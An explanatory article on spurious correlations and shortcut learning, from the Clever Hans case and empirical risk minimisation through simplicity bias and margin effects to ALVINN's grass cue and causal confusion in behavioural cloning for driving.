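# Spurious correlations learned when optimising a performance measure

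## How training for a score selects any signal that predicts

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a pattern and the right answer that holds in the training data but not reliably where the model is used. The classic illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps neared the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not.

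Counting right answers could not have distinguished doing arithmetic from reading posture while someone who knew the answer was in view. Training a model to maximise a score has the same weakness, and one formula shows why.

### The rule with the lowest average loss

Supervised learning begins with *n* examples. Each pairs an input *x*, such as a photograph, with an answer *y* that a person or an instrument has supplied. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between a rule's output *f*(*x*) and the answer into a number. Training then searches a family of rules *F* (all the possible settings of one neural network's weights, say) for the rule with the lowest average:

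$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f\in F}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. When the answers are categories, the usual loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the right answer. Gradient descent, the standard search method, starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

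Apart from the search method, which this section discusses later, the formula contains everything that shapes the result: inputs, answers, a loss and a family of rules. It has no term for whether a pattern in *x* causes *y*, follows from *y* or shares a cause with it, or for whether a person could see or name the pattern. Two rules that give the same outputs on the examples have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

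*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with a standard test case in which a model must sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The model receives images and labels but no definition of a waterbird. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, so the model can label most of them correctly by detecting the water.

### What makes a correlation spurious

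Call any pattern that helps to predict the answer a cue. A core feature is a cue that stays predictive wherever people mean to use the model, as the bird's own body does here. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal definition. They split the input into two parts, *z*<sub>core</sub> and *z*<sub>spurious</sub>, which earn their names if both of these statements hold:

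$$\text{in training:}\quad z_{\text{spurious}}\not\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}\qquad\qquad\text{in use:}\quad z_{\text{spurious}}\perp y\mid z_{\text{core}}$$

The sign ⊥ stands for statistical independence and the vertical bar for "given". The spurious cue therefore adds information about the answer beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in use. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue. The term became common with a 2020 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which, according to the survey, describes a shortcut as an unintended solution that still performs well on the training data.

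The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation is real. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, both in the world and in the photographs. The survey calls such correlations world-induced and separates them from sampling-induced ones, which arise only from how the data was collected. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the label only in that collection. Calling either kind of correlation spurious is a judgement about the task and about where the correlation will continue to hold. If the task were to identify the habitat instead of the bird, the background would be the core feature. The survey also objects to an earlier definition that tied spuriousness to the strength of the correlation, since a cue can match the label in every training example and still be the wrong one to use. Statistics computed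 on the training data alone cannot determine whether a correlation is spurious.

### A worked example

Suppose the answer *y* is +1 or −1, each equally common. A core feature *c*, also ±1, agrees with the answer 80% of the time, and a spurious cue *s* agrees with it 95% of the time. Given the answer, *c* and *s* are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

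By Bayes' rule the evidence from independent sources adds up on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of +1 divided by the probability of −1. A source that is right 80% of the time contributes log(0.80/0.20) = log 4, and one that is right 95% of the time contributes log(0.95/0.05) = log 19:

$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid c,s)}{P(y=-1\mid c,s)}=c\,\log 4+s\,\log 19\;\approx\;1.39\,c+2.94\,s$$

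These weights minimise the log loss, and a logistic regression will find them with enough data. The sum always has the same sign as *s*, even when *c* disagrees, because log 19 is larger than log 4. So the best yes-or-no rule is to answer *s*. The core feature affects only the stated confidence, which is about 99% when the two features agree and about 83% when they disagree.

| Where the rule runs | Cue matches the answer | Accuracy of the fitted rule | Accuracy of the core feature alone | Log loss of the fitted rule |
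|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and held-out data | 95% | 95% | 80% | 0.16 |
| In use, cue uninformative | 50% | 50% | 80% | 1.16 |
| In use, cue reversed | 5% | 5% | 80% | 2.16 |

A held-out test set consists of examples from the same source that the developers kept aside during training. It doesn't reveal the problem here, because the cue is right 95% of the time there too. Anyone comparing two candidate models on it would reject the one that uses only the core feature, which has 80% accuracy and a log loss of 0.50. Once the cue stops working, that model does better than the fitted rule. When the cue is uninformative, the fitted rule's log loss is even higher than the 0.69 that results from guessing at random with 50% confidence.

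The row for the reversed cue goes a little beyond the formal definition, since a cue that is wrong 95% of the time is still informative to anyone who knows about the reversal. Experimenters like to reverse a cue because this shows most clearly whether a model relies on it. The fitted rule can lose its advantage without a reversal, because it beats the core feature only when the cue matches the answer more than 80% of the time in use.

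Several cues can together outweigh the core feature even when each is weaker than it. Suppose there are two further cues, each right 75% of the time and independent given the answer. Each has weight log 3. When both oppose the core feature, their combined weight of log 9 exceeds its weight of log 4, so the prediction follows the cues. An image with thousands of pixels contains many weak cues that can add up in this way.

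Tanaka and colleagues report a similar case from outside image recognition. Their model predicts which of two optimisation programs will do better on a numerical problem, using summary statistics of the problem's values. Both programs only check which values are lower, so stretching the scale of values unevenly while keeping their order doesn't affect the programs' performance, but it does change many of the statistics. The model explained 85% of the variation in the target on the original test problems (an *R*² of 0.85), but only 23% on stretched versions of the same problems. A model restricted to statistics that the stretching cannot alter had an *R*² of 0.45 on both sets, which was much lower than the first model's on the original problems but about twice as high on the stretched ones.

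### When the core feature is perfect

In the example, training favours the cue because it is more informative. But networks also pick up cues that fail elsewhere when they are trained on tasks where the core feature always determines the answer. In bird photographs, for instance, a rule that correctly identifies the bird from its body can bring the loss to zero without using the water. Under the formal definition above, such a task has no spurious cues, because nothing can add information to a feature that already determines the answer. From here on, this report therefore uses the looser definition, a link that holds in training but not reliably in use. Since the loss no longer favours the cue in these tasks, the explanation has to come from the search method.

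#### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made precise the old observation that gradient descent tends towards simple rules. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs only one straight cut is simpler than one that needs a boundary zigzagging between alternating bands.

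Shah and colleagues' smallest case shows the mechanism. The first coordinate of the input is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second also determines the class, but it is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. At the start of training, the push on each weight is roughly the average, over the examples, of the label times the coordinate. For the first coordinate, all the examples push the weight in the same direction. For the second, the examples at −1 cancel those at +1, so the average is close to zero. The first weight therefore grows first, and once it classifies the examples by a wide margin, the loss is nearly zero and puts little pressure on the second weight. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, where the weights on the second coordinate hardly change from their starting values.

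The researchers then ran a test on images. Each image in their MNIST-CIFAR set stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Either half is enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class, as a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard image networks trained on 50,000 of the stacked images all reached 100%. Replacing the photographs with random ones left these networks' outputs essentially unchanged, but replacing the digits made the outputs unrelated to the right answer, which showed that the networks had learned nothing usable from the photographs.

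A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that training simply minimises the loss. Here the simple coordinate was noisy and could support at most 95% accuracy, while several banded coordinates each supported 100%. Networks trained without the noisy coordinate reached 100% on test data. Networks trained with it ignored the banded coordinates and stopped at 94 to 95%, and a search over learning rates and other settings did not help.

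It is unclear how far this bias carries over to ordinary data. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious cues people worry about are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature" to apply to natural ones. Later work also suggests that the bias may not be a fixed property of networks. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) used a modified form of gradient descent that proceeds in rounds, and found that much more information about the photographs could be recovered from networks in the late rounds than in the early ones. Networks therefore make little use of the photographs because of the standard way of training.

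A bias towards the dominant feature can also help. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares training algorithms on images of digits, with a single added pixel as the spurious cue. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the dominant feature, so plain stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer algorithm that learns both features at once. As the pixel grew brighter, Muon came to do better.

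Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a prediction about the amount of data. They treat learning as compression. A rule *p* costs some number of bits *L*(*p*) to describe, plus *D*(*p*) extra bits per example for the answers it predicts imperfectly, so with *N* examples the learner should settle on the rule with the smallest

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$$

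A simple spurious rule has a low *L* and a higher *D*. The core rule overtakes it once *N* exceeds the difference in *L* divided by the difference in *D*. If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves a tenth of a bit per example, that happens at 100,000 examples. Below that number, more data helps. But by the same formula, if a complicated, unreliable cue predicts better than the core feature, enough data will eventually favour that cue, and a smaller dataset would have been safer. Marty and colleagues report that neural networks followed the predicted sequence on a test set of digits carrying both a colour and a watermark. In the 80/95 example, the cue is as simple as the core feature and predicts better, so the core rule never overtakes it and extra data only makes the estimates of the wrong weights more precise.

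#### Geometric skew

Simplicity doesn't fully explain why models use spurious cues, because they also use cues that are less accurate than the core feature and no simpler. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tried to explain those cases. They studied only tasks that should be easy, where the core feature determines the answer, a single straight boundary on that feature is enough to separate the classes, and the cue takes only two values and is sometimes wrong.

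The margin of an example is the model's output times the correct label (±1), so a positive margin means a correct classification. The max-margin classifier is the linear rule with the shortest weight vector among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the log loss tends towards this classifier if it runs long enough.

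In the simplest easy task, where one coordinate is the answer and the other is the cue, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, however strong the correlation. Real data differ because fitting more training examples with core features takes a longer weight vector. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on digits and photographs, and suspect that it happens because larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples. A cue divides the training set into a large majority, where it matches the answer, and a small minority, where it does not. Fitting every example with core features alone takes a long vector. But a modest weight on the cue fits the majority, and a short vector of core-feature weights is enough to fit the few exceptions. The combination is shorter overall, so the max-margin classifier uses the cue.

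The cue is scaled to ±1, and *r* is the length of the vector that fits the exceptions divided by the length of the vector that fits all the examples. By the theorem, the weight on the cue lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. As exceptions become rarer, *r* falls towards 0 and the weight rises to about 1. Reversing the cue then subtracts 2 from a margin of about 1, which flips the answer. When exceptions are common, *r* is close to 1 and the upper bound on the weight is close to 0.

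Their clearest numbers come from a health dataset, where a linear classifier uses height, weight, habits and means of transport to sort people into lower and higher levels of obesity. In the full data, use of public transport had almost no correlation with the label. A max-margin classifier trained on that data classified every test case correctly, and its weight on public transport was 0.008 of the length of its weight vector. The researchers then drew a biased training sample in which public transport matched the label for 581 people and failed to match it for 10. Training on this sample raised the share to 0.12. Even with that small weight, accuracy was 42 percentage points lower on test cases where the cue did not match the label (57.2%) than where it did (99.5%). The researchers created this correlation themselves, and they note a lack of datasets with natural cues that anyone can measure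 and manipulate.

Models can learn spurious cues even when they have fewer adjustable weights than training examples. Many researchers had blamed overparameterisation, which means having more weights than examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count Nagarajan and colleagues among them, although Nagarajan and colleagues describe their own results as agnostic on the point. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. One input gave the answer perfectly. Another, the spurious cue, was ten times larger in scale and gave the correct answer 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on test data with the cue reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

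The model got there by using the noise coordinates. Because the cue has a large scale, a small weight on it is enough for the examples it gets right. The model can then fit the 100 or so exceptions using chance patterns in the noise. Those patterns don't hold on new data, where accuracy was about 90% for examples that the cue gets right and about 30% for the rest. Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins itself. They prove that, with fewer weights than examples, a linear rule that gives every example the *same* margin must rely on the perfect feature alone.

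#### Statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues found another reason a classifier can learn to rely on the cue. Gradient descent approaches the max-margin classifier so slowly that the trained model can still use the cue, even when the max-margin classifier would ignore it.

In the earlier two-coordinate task, the core coordinate equals the answer and the cue (±1) matches it with probability *p*. All the weights start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step, which moves the weights along the average of the answer times the input. This average is 1 for the core coordinate and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for the cue, which is 0.9 when *p* is 0.95. The first step therefore changes the cue's weight nearly as much as the core coordinate's, and can change it more if the cue is larger in scale. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*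 (2026) reaches the same comparison in its two-feature model, where behaviour changes over when the cue's strength times (2*p* − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength.

What happens next has an exact solution if the loss is exponential, a close relative of the log loss, and the steps are infinitely small. After training time *t*,

$$w_{\text{core}}+w_{\text{cue}}=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_{\text{core}}-w_{\text{cue}}=\ln\big(1+2(1-p)t\big)$$

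For *p* = 0.95, the weight on the cue is 84% of the weight on the core feature at *t* = 1, 37% at *t* = 100, 18% at *t* = 10,000 and still 11% at *t* = 1,000,000. The ratio falls because the cue weight rises to ½ ln 19 and stays there while the core weight keeps growing. The core weight grows only logarithmically because the errors that drive learning have almost vanished. The cue weight's limit is half the log 19 in the worked example because the loss is different.

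In this small task, the weight left on the cue does no visible harm, because the core weight is always larger and a reversed cue only narrows the margin. It becomes dangerous when the cue is stronger in use than it was in training, or when the core feature is harder to read than a single clean coordinate. To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took 30,000 images of digits and made two copies of each, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue opposing it. They then repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which enlarged the set from 60,000 images to 330,000. Repeating an image doesn't change the geometry of the data, so any difference had to come from how often each kind of image appeared. Networks trained on the repeated set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue. In a parallel experiment with photographs, though,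 even the balanced set did not produce fully robust networks, and the researchers suspect causes specific to neural networks that their linear theory leaves out.

### Neither overfitting nor the wrong measure

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on held-out examples from the same source. People usually test for overfitting with a held-out set and fix it with more data from that source. Neither helps in the 80/95 example, where the fitted rule scores 95% on both sets and no rule could do better on either.

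In practice, a model can both overfit and rely on a spurious cue. The linear model of Puli and colleagues memorised the training examples that were exceptions to the cue, which is ordinary overfitting. Weighting its accuracy on each of the two groups by how common that group was in training gives an estimated accuracy of around 84% on ordinary held-out data, against 100% on the training set. A developer would notice that gap but could not tell from it that accuracy falls below 40% when the cue reverses.

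The problem comes from the data used to compute the measure, not from the choice of measure. A measure is badly chosen when a high value is not what people want, as when a service counts clicks but its owners want satisfied readers. Accuracy at telling waterbirds from landbirds is exactly what the bird-sorter's owner wants. In the worked example, accuracy computed on data from the place of use would rank the core feature first.

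Sometimes different rules earn the same score. On the stacked images, a model can score 100% by reading the digit alone or by reading the digit together with the photograph. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020. One training procedure can return many models that score alike on held-out data but behave differently in use. The search method, or even the random starting weights, then determines which model the developer gets, and the score doesn't show which one it is.

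### Two questions to put to every cue

A cue is stable if its link with the answer holds wherever people use the model, and intelligible if a person can recognise and name it. These properties are independent, so a cue that seems sensible to a person may not last. They also call for different evidence. Somebody who knows the subject can judge intelligibility by looking at the cue, but testing stability takes data from other places and times, or an intervention of the kind Pfungst made when he put blinders on the horse.

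Many cues are unstable but easy to name, such as the water behind a bird, a brake light on a dashboard, or a mark that reveals which hospital took an X-ray. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example of a cue that is neither stable nor intelligible. They took 18,000 photographs of cats and dogs, emptied the red channel, and split each image between the blue and green channels. Nearly all the images had 95% of their brightness in blue and looked bluish, while about 20, chosen without regard to the animal, looked greenish. Colour therefore had no correlation with the label, and a person checking the dataset for one would have found nothing. Yet when every test image was greenish, a network's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points or more.

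They argue informally that the network used the difference between the blue and green channels. Subtracting green from blue gives a faithful copy of a bluish picture but a photographic negative of a greenish one. Weights that use this difference to detect a dog work on almost every training image but fail on the negatives. The failure diminished when greenish pictures made up 10% of the training set instead of 0.1%.

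The remaining combination, stable but unintelligible, makes it hard to screen cues by eye. A disease might leave a texture in a scan that is too faint for a radiologist to see but appears in every hospital because the disease itself produces it. Discarding every cue that nobody can name would remove this texture, and keeping cues because they look familiar could also retain the hospital's mark.

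## Driving networks that copied the driver from the wrong cues

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau developed as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, learned to steer by the grass beside the road. The grass was a useful cue along most of a highway, but ALVINN swerved at a bridge that had no grass.

### How ALVINN learned to steer

ALVINN was a small network. The version described in Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), had fewer than 4,000 connections. Its input was a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 brightness values. These 960 values fed four hidden units, which fed a row of 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The target during training was a hill of activation across the output units, centred on the direction in which a human driver was steering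 at that moment. When the network drove, the vehicle followed the centre of the hill that the network produced. Pomerleau explained in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that this allowed finer corrections than picking the most active unit.

Training took about four minutes of human driving, or roughly 100 rounds. In each 2.5-second round, the onboard computers took a new image, paired it with the driver's steering direction and adjusted the weights to bring the network's output closer to the driver's.

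This way of learning is now called behavioural cloning. It is ordinary supervised learning in which the inputs are what an expert observed and the answers are what the expert did. The learned rule for choosing actions from observations is called a policy. The formula for the lowest average loss applies unchanged, with the camera image as *x* and the driver's steering as *y*.

A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the data recorded for cloning contain no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau dealt with this weakness early on by having the computer make 14 shifted and rotated copies of each image, as if the vehicle were off-centre or pointing the wrong way, and calculate the steering that would correct each one. He also kept a store of 200 recent examples so that a long bend or straight would not dominate training. On a 100-metre test stretch, a network trained on the raw images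 alone soon drove off the road. With the copies and the store, the vehicle's average position was 2.7 centimetres from the centre.

### The swerve at the bridge

In 2016, Pomerleau told the story of the bridge to a *Nature* journalist, whose article also appeared in Scientific American as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* By his account, he was testing the system in a Humvee on city streets in 1991 when the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. After extensively testing how the network responded to different images, he discovered that it had been using grassy roadsides to find the direction of the road.

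The story was recalled 25 years later, but the thesis, dated February 1992, records what is very probably the same event, although it places it on a four-lane divided highway instead of city streets. Pomerleau had trained the network on two miles of that highway. The network then drove about four miles, until it came to a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge of the road. The vehicle swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to intervene.

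The thesis also explains why the grass was informative. Grass reflects little blue light, so Pomerleau's preprocessing made it look dark, and the strip beside the road appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The further left the vehicle was, the larger the triangle and the more the driver needed to steer right. That corner contained nothing but grass throughout the two miles of training, so the size of the triangle was a good measure of how far to turn.

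Two pieces of evidence in the thesis connect this cue to the network's errors. Pictures of the weights between the image and each hidden unit show that the weights were large in the upper corners, where the grass and passing traffic appear, and that the network made little use of the centre and bottom of the image. In a test on 180 images, the network's average steering error on the 32 with a guardrail on the left was more than twice its average on the whole set. The weights alone would have been weaker evidence, since Pomerleau himself found features in such pictures that he could not explain.

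He therefore developed another technique, which he called sensitivity analysis. He presented images in which the road's position and heading varied step by step, and recorded how strongly each hidden unit responded. He then multiplied each response by the weight from that unit to the correct steering output to get the unit's contribution to the right answer in each situation. The method revealed faults that the weight pictures had not. For example, a network trained only on straight stretches and right turns suppressed the correct output whenever the road required a left turn.

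This resembles the testing that Pomerleau described in 2016, but the worked examples in the thesis vary the road, not the grass. The method also requires an experimenter to choose what to vary. An experimenter who never thought of the grass could have kept varying the road's position without learning that the network relied on the roadside.

### Why more driving would not have removed the cue

Pomerleau argued that training for longer, so that the data include some bridges, would not work. Grass is a good guide over many miles of highway, so using it lowers the total error even when the training data include a few places where it fails.

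His argument fits in one line. Suppose that using the grass lowers the error by *a* on each image with grass and raises it by *b* on each image without it, and that a fraction *q* of the images have no grass. Training then favours the grass whenever

$$(1-q)\,a>q\,b$$

If one image in a hundred has no grass, relying on grass lowers the average loss as long as the extra error on that image is less than 99 times the reduction in error on each of the others. The average loss doesn't reflect that a large steering error on a bridge can end in a crash, while many small improvements on an open road make little difference.

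Pomerleau also considered giving more weight to images on which the network and the driver disagreed. This would make rare situations count for more, but people sometimes steer carelessly, and the network would learn those lapses too. The extra weight also wouldn't help with a bridge that never appeared in training.

He then tried adding random noise to every pixel, a common way to stop networks from relying on quirks of the training data. The noise made steering worse, especially on the guardrail images. It hid thin lane markings but left the large patch of grass visible, so the network depended on the grass even more.

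Pomerleau solved this problem by altering the training images in ways that resembled the variation on real roads. Three out of four times that his program showed the network a training image, it altered one patch of the image, usually near an upper corner. If the chosen spot belonged to an existing feature, such as the grass, the program changed that feature's brightness. Otherwise it painted in a new feature, with a shape taken partly from the network's own weights, that looked something like a guardrail or passing car. Because the correct steering direction stayed the same, these changes broke its correlation with the grass.

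After this training, the weights in the upper corners were small, and the network relied mainly on the line along the left edge of the lane. Its steering error on the guardrail images no longer differed significantly from its error on the whole test set. It drove across the bridge where the earlier network had failed. Its best run was 21.2 miles and ended when the width of the road changed, but two other runs were only slightly over 10 miles, so the distances are a rough comparison. Crossing the same bridge is better evidence that Pomerleau had found the right cause.

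His solution required him to know in advance what might change. He assumed that objects beside the road were less reliable than markings on it and wrote this into the program, so the network did not have to learn it from the driver's behaviour.

### A cue that the policy itself controls

Grass stopped being a reliable cue because the surroundings changed. In behavioural cloning, a cue can also fail on a familiar road in familiar weather, because the policy's own actions affect what it observes next.

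The first version of ALVINN had an extra input that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an extra output that had to indicate the same for the current one. The answer rarely changes from one image to the next, so a network could get it right almost every time by copying the input to the output. In *ALVINN*, the first paper on the system, Pomerleau prevented this by giving the input random values early in training and supplying the true values only after the network had learned to work out the answer from the image.

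In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) described the general problem of causal confusion, or causal misidentification, in which a cloned policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause.

Their illustration is a hypothetical car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from images that include the dashboard, and an otherwise identical one learns from images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well because it had to learn to brake for things like pedestrians. The network trained with the dashboard does not drive well, because it learned to brake when the light is on.

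The light predicts the driver's action well because that action rarely changes from one frame to the next. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and the driver presses or releases the brake once every five seconds on average. The driver's action then changes on one frame in 50. If the light in each frame shows what the driver did in the frame before, a policy that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver on 98% of frames. It is wrong on the frames where the driver starts or stops braking.

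Once this policy drives the car, its own earlier action controls the light. Write *A*<sup>t</sup> for the action at time *t* and *L*<sup>t</sup> for the light, with 1 for on and 0 for off:

$$A^t=L^t,\qquad L^t=A^{t-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad A^t=A^{t-1}=\dots=A^0$$

If a network brakes only when the brake light is already on, a car that starts with its brake off never brakes. A rule that was wrong on 2% of the recorded frames now fails on every frame where braking is needed. A real network would also use other cues and fail less completely, but the more weight it gave the light, the more it would tend to repeat its last action.

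#### The causal graph

De Haan and colleagues represent the situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The current state consists of several variables, such as the position of a pedestrian and whether the brake light is on. Only some of these variables, including the pedestrian's position but not the brake light, have arrows to the expert's current action. The previous state and action together have arrows to every variable in the current state.

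This makes the past a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. A moment ago, the driver braked for a pedestrian, which turned on the light. The pedestrian is still in the road, so the driver is still braking. The light and the current braking therefore appear together in the recordings, although switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

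Ordinary training estimates what the expert does when the light *happens* to be on. A policy whose own actions affect the states it encounters needs to know what the expert would do if somebody *set* the light to on, which statisticians write as *p*(*A* | do(*X*)). De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, predicting this correctly requires the correct causal graph. The links from true causes to the expert's action still hold when the policy drives instead of the expert, but other links may not.

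A network that relies on the light can still have a low validation loss, because the expert's foot controlled the light in the held-out frames too. The earlier worked example had the same problem.

### Experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested this on five standard simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a car is too weak to climb a hill without first rocking back and forth; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task, one policy received the usual observations and a second also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol drawn on the game screen. The two policies had identical architectures and learned from the same demonstrations. In MountainCar and Hopper, the first policy received random noise in place of the previous action, so both had the same number of inputs.

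All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The task scores of policies given the usual observations approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that were also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower validation loss but scored worse when it played.

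The researchers added the cue themselves and changed nothing else, so these experiments are good evidence that access to the previous action caused the drop. They do not show how often such cues cause trouble in real driving. For that, de Haan and colleagues turned to earlier work in which policies received a history of the vehicle's motion. This history contains useful information, such as the vehicle's speed, but it also reveals what the driver has just been doing.

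The clearest figures come from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* using overhead views. One policy also received the car's past positions. Perplexity here measures how poorly a policy predicts expert actions held out from training, so lower is better.

| Policy | Held-out perplexity | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
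| With motion history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without motion history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with the history predicted the expert better on held-out data but drove worse. It covered a little over half the distance that the policy without the history did, and had nearly twice as many collisions. The better held-out score rules out the simplest explanation, that the extra inputs caused ordinary overfitting.

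De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence that causal confusion is common in realistic settings, which seems somewhat too strong. The collision figures vary widely, with a spread of 5.72 around an average of 6.49. The comparison also shows the symptom without identifying the cue, because nobody tested whether changing the recorded history while holding the scene fixed would change the policy's action. Still, causal confusion would produce this pattern, and de Haan and colleagues cite two other projects in which adding history also made driving worse, one from 2006 on off-road driving and one on the driving system ChauffeurNet.

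### Searching for the expert's causes

Because the demonstrations may not be enough to identify which inputs caused the expert's actions, De Haan and colleagues proposed training a policy for every possible set of causes and then using new evidence to choose between the policies.

With *n* variables in the state, each of which may or may not be a cause, there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible graphs. For the 30 variables they used in Pong, that is about a billion, so training a separate network for each is out of the question. They trained a single network instead. A graph *G* is a list of *n* ones and zeros, with a one for each supposed cause. At each training step, the computer draws a graph at random, multiplies the state *X* by it entry by entry, which blanks out the supposed non-causes, and gives the network both the result and the list:

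$$\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{G}\Big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X\odot G,\;G]),\,A\big)\Big]$$

Here *φ* is the network's weights, *A* is the expert's action and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Without the list, a zero in the blanked-out state could be either a missing value or a real zero. After training, fixing *G* turns the network into the policy for that graph. In the car example, setting the light's entry to zero gives a policy that cannot use the light to decide when to brake.

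The new evidence can come from an expert, whom the computer queries about the states where a mixture of the policies disagrees most when run. A state with the light off and a pedestrian ahead would be useful, since policies that use the light would act differently there from those that ignore it. If no expert is available, the computer can instead run the policies and record the total reward from each trial.

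Nobody can try a billion graphs, so De Haan and colleagues assume that each variable changes a graph's score by a fixed amount, whatever other variables the graph includes. A linear regression on the trials then estimates that amount for each variable, so Pong needs about 30 estimates instead of a billion scores. Later trials are more likely to use the graphs that look best so far.

On the small tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs recovered the correct causes and most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of labels to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Trial runs also produced large improvements in all three Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown the resulting policy matched one that had never received the previous action. To check what the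 chosen graph had kept in Pong, the researchers replaced the variables it excluded with random values and reconstructed the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same, but the symbol for the previous action changed.

The method has several limits, and some of them matter a lot for driving:

- It needs variables that separate causes from irrelevant information. Pixels do not do this, so for the games the researchers first trained another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. This step cost some performance even without the added cue. When they deliberately mixed the variables in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.
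- Expert queries did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for doing well in the game.
- Trial runs require somebody to let unproven policies act. That is harmless in Pong, but on a public road the policy that waits for the brake light would have to drive.

They tested the remedy only on these simulated tasks, and named realistic settings as future work.

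### Hiding the past, and the cars that would not start

A simpler remedy is to hide past actions from the network some of the time. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained ChauffeurNet with dropout on inputs that could reveal past actions, blanking them out at random during training so that the network had to learn to drive without them.

De Haan and colleagues compared their search with a version of ChauffeurNet's dropout. Dropout helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though clearly less than the search did, and among the Atari games it helped only in UpNDown. Its benefit was probably limited because dropout teaches a network to manage without a cue but does not stop it from using the cue when it is present, and at test time all the inputs are present, including the previous action. The comparison is a little unfair to ChauffeurNet, because its developers chose to blank out the inputs they suspected,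 while De Haan and colleagues blanked out every variable at random, including the true causes.

Some inputs, such as a car's own speed, are hard to handle either by hiding them or by searching for a causal graph. A driver needs to consider speed when deciding how hard to brake, but speed also reveals what the driver was doing a moment ago. A 2019 paper by Codevilla and colleagues on the limits of behavioural cloning examined the consequences, and de Haan and colleagues cite it as confirming causal confusion in realistic driving. In recorded driving, a car that is standing still, for instance at a red light, is almost always still standing a fraction of a second later. A cloned policy can therefore learn that zero speed means no acceleration, and after stopping at a red light it may stay there when the light turns green.

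Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. Other researchers use the term "copycat problem" for a policy that repeats the expert's previous action, as in the brake light example. Removing speed from the input would stop the policy from using it directly, but would also remove information it needs. Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the network to predict speed from the camera image, which encourages it to extract more information from the scene about how fast a car should be going.

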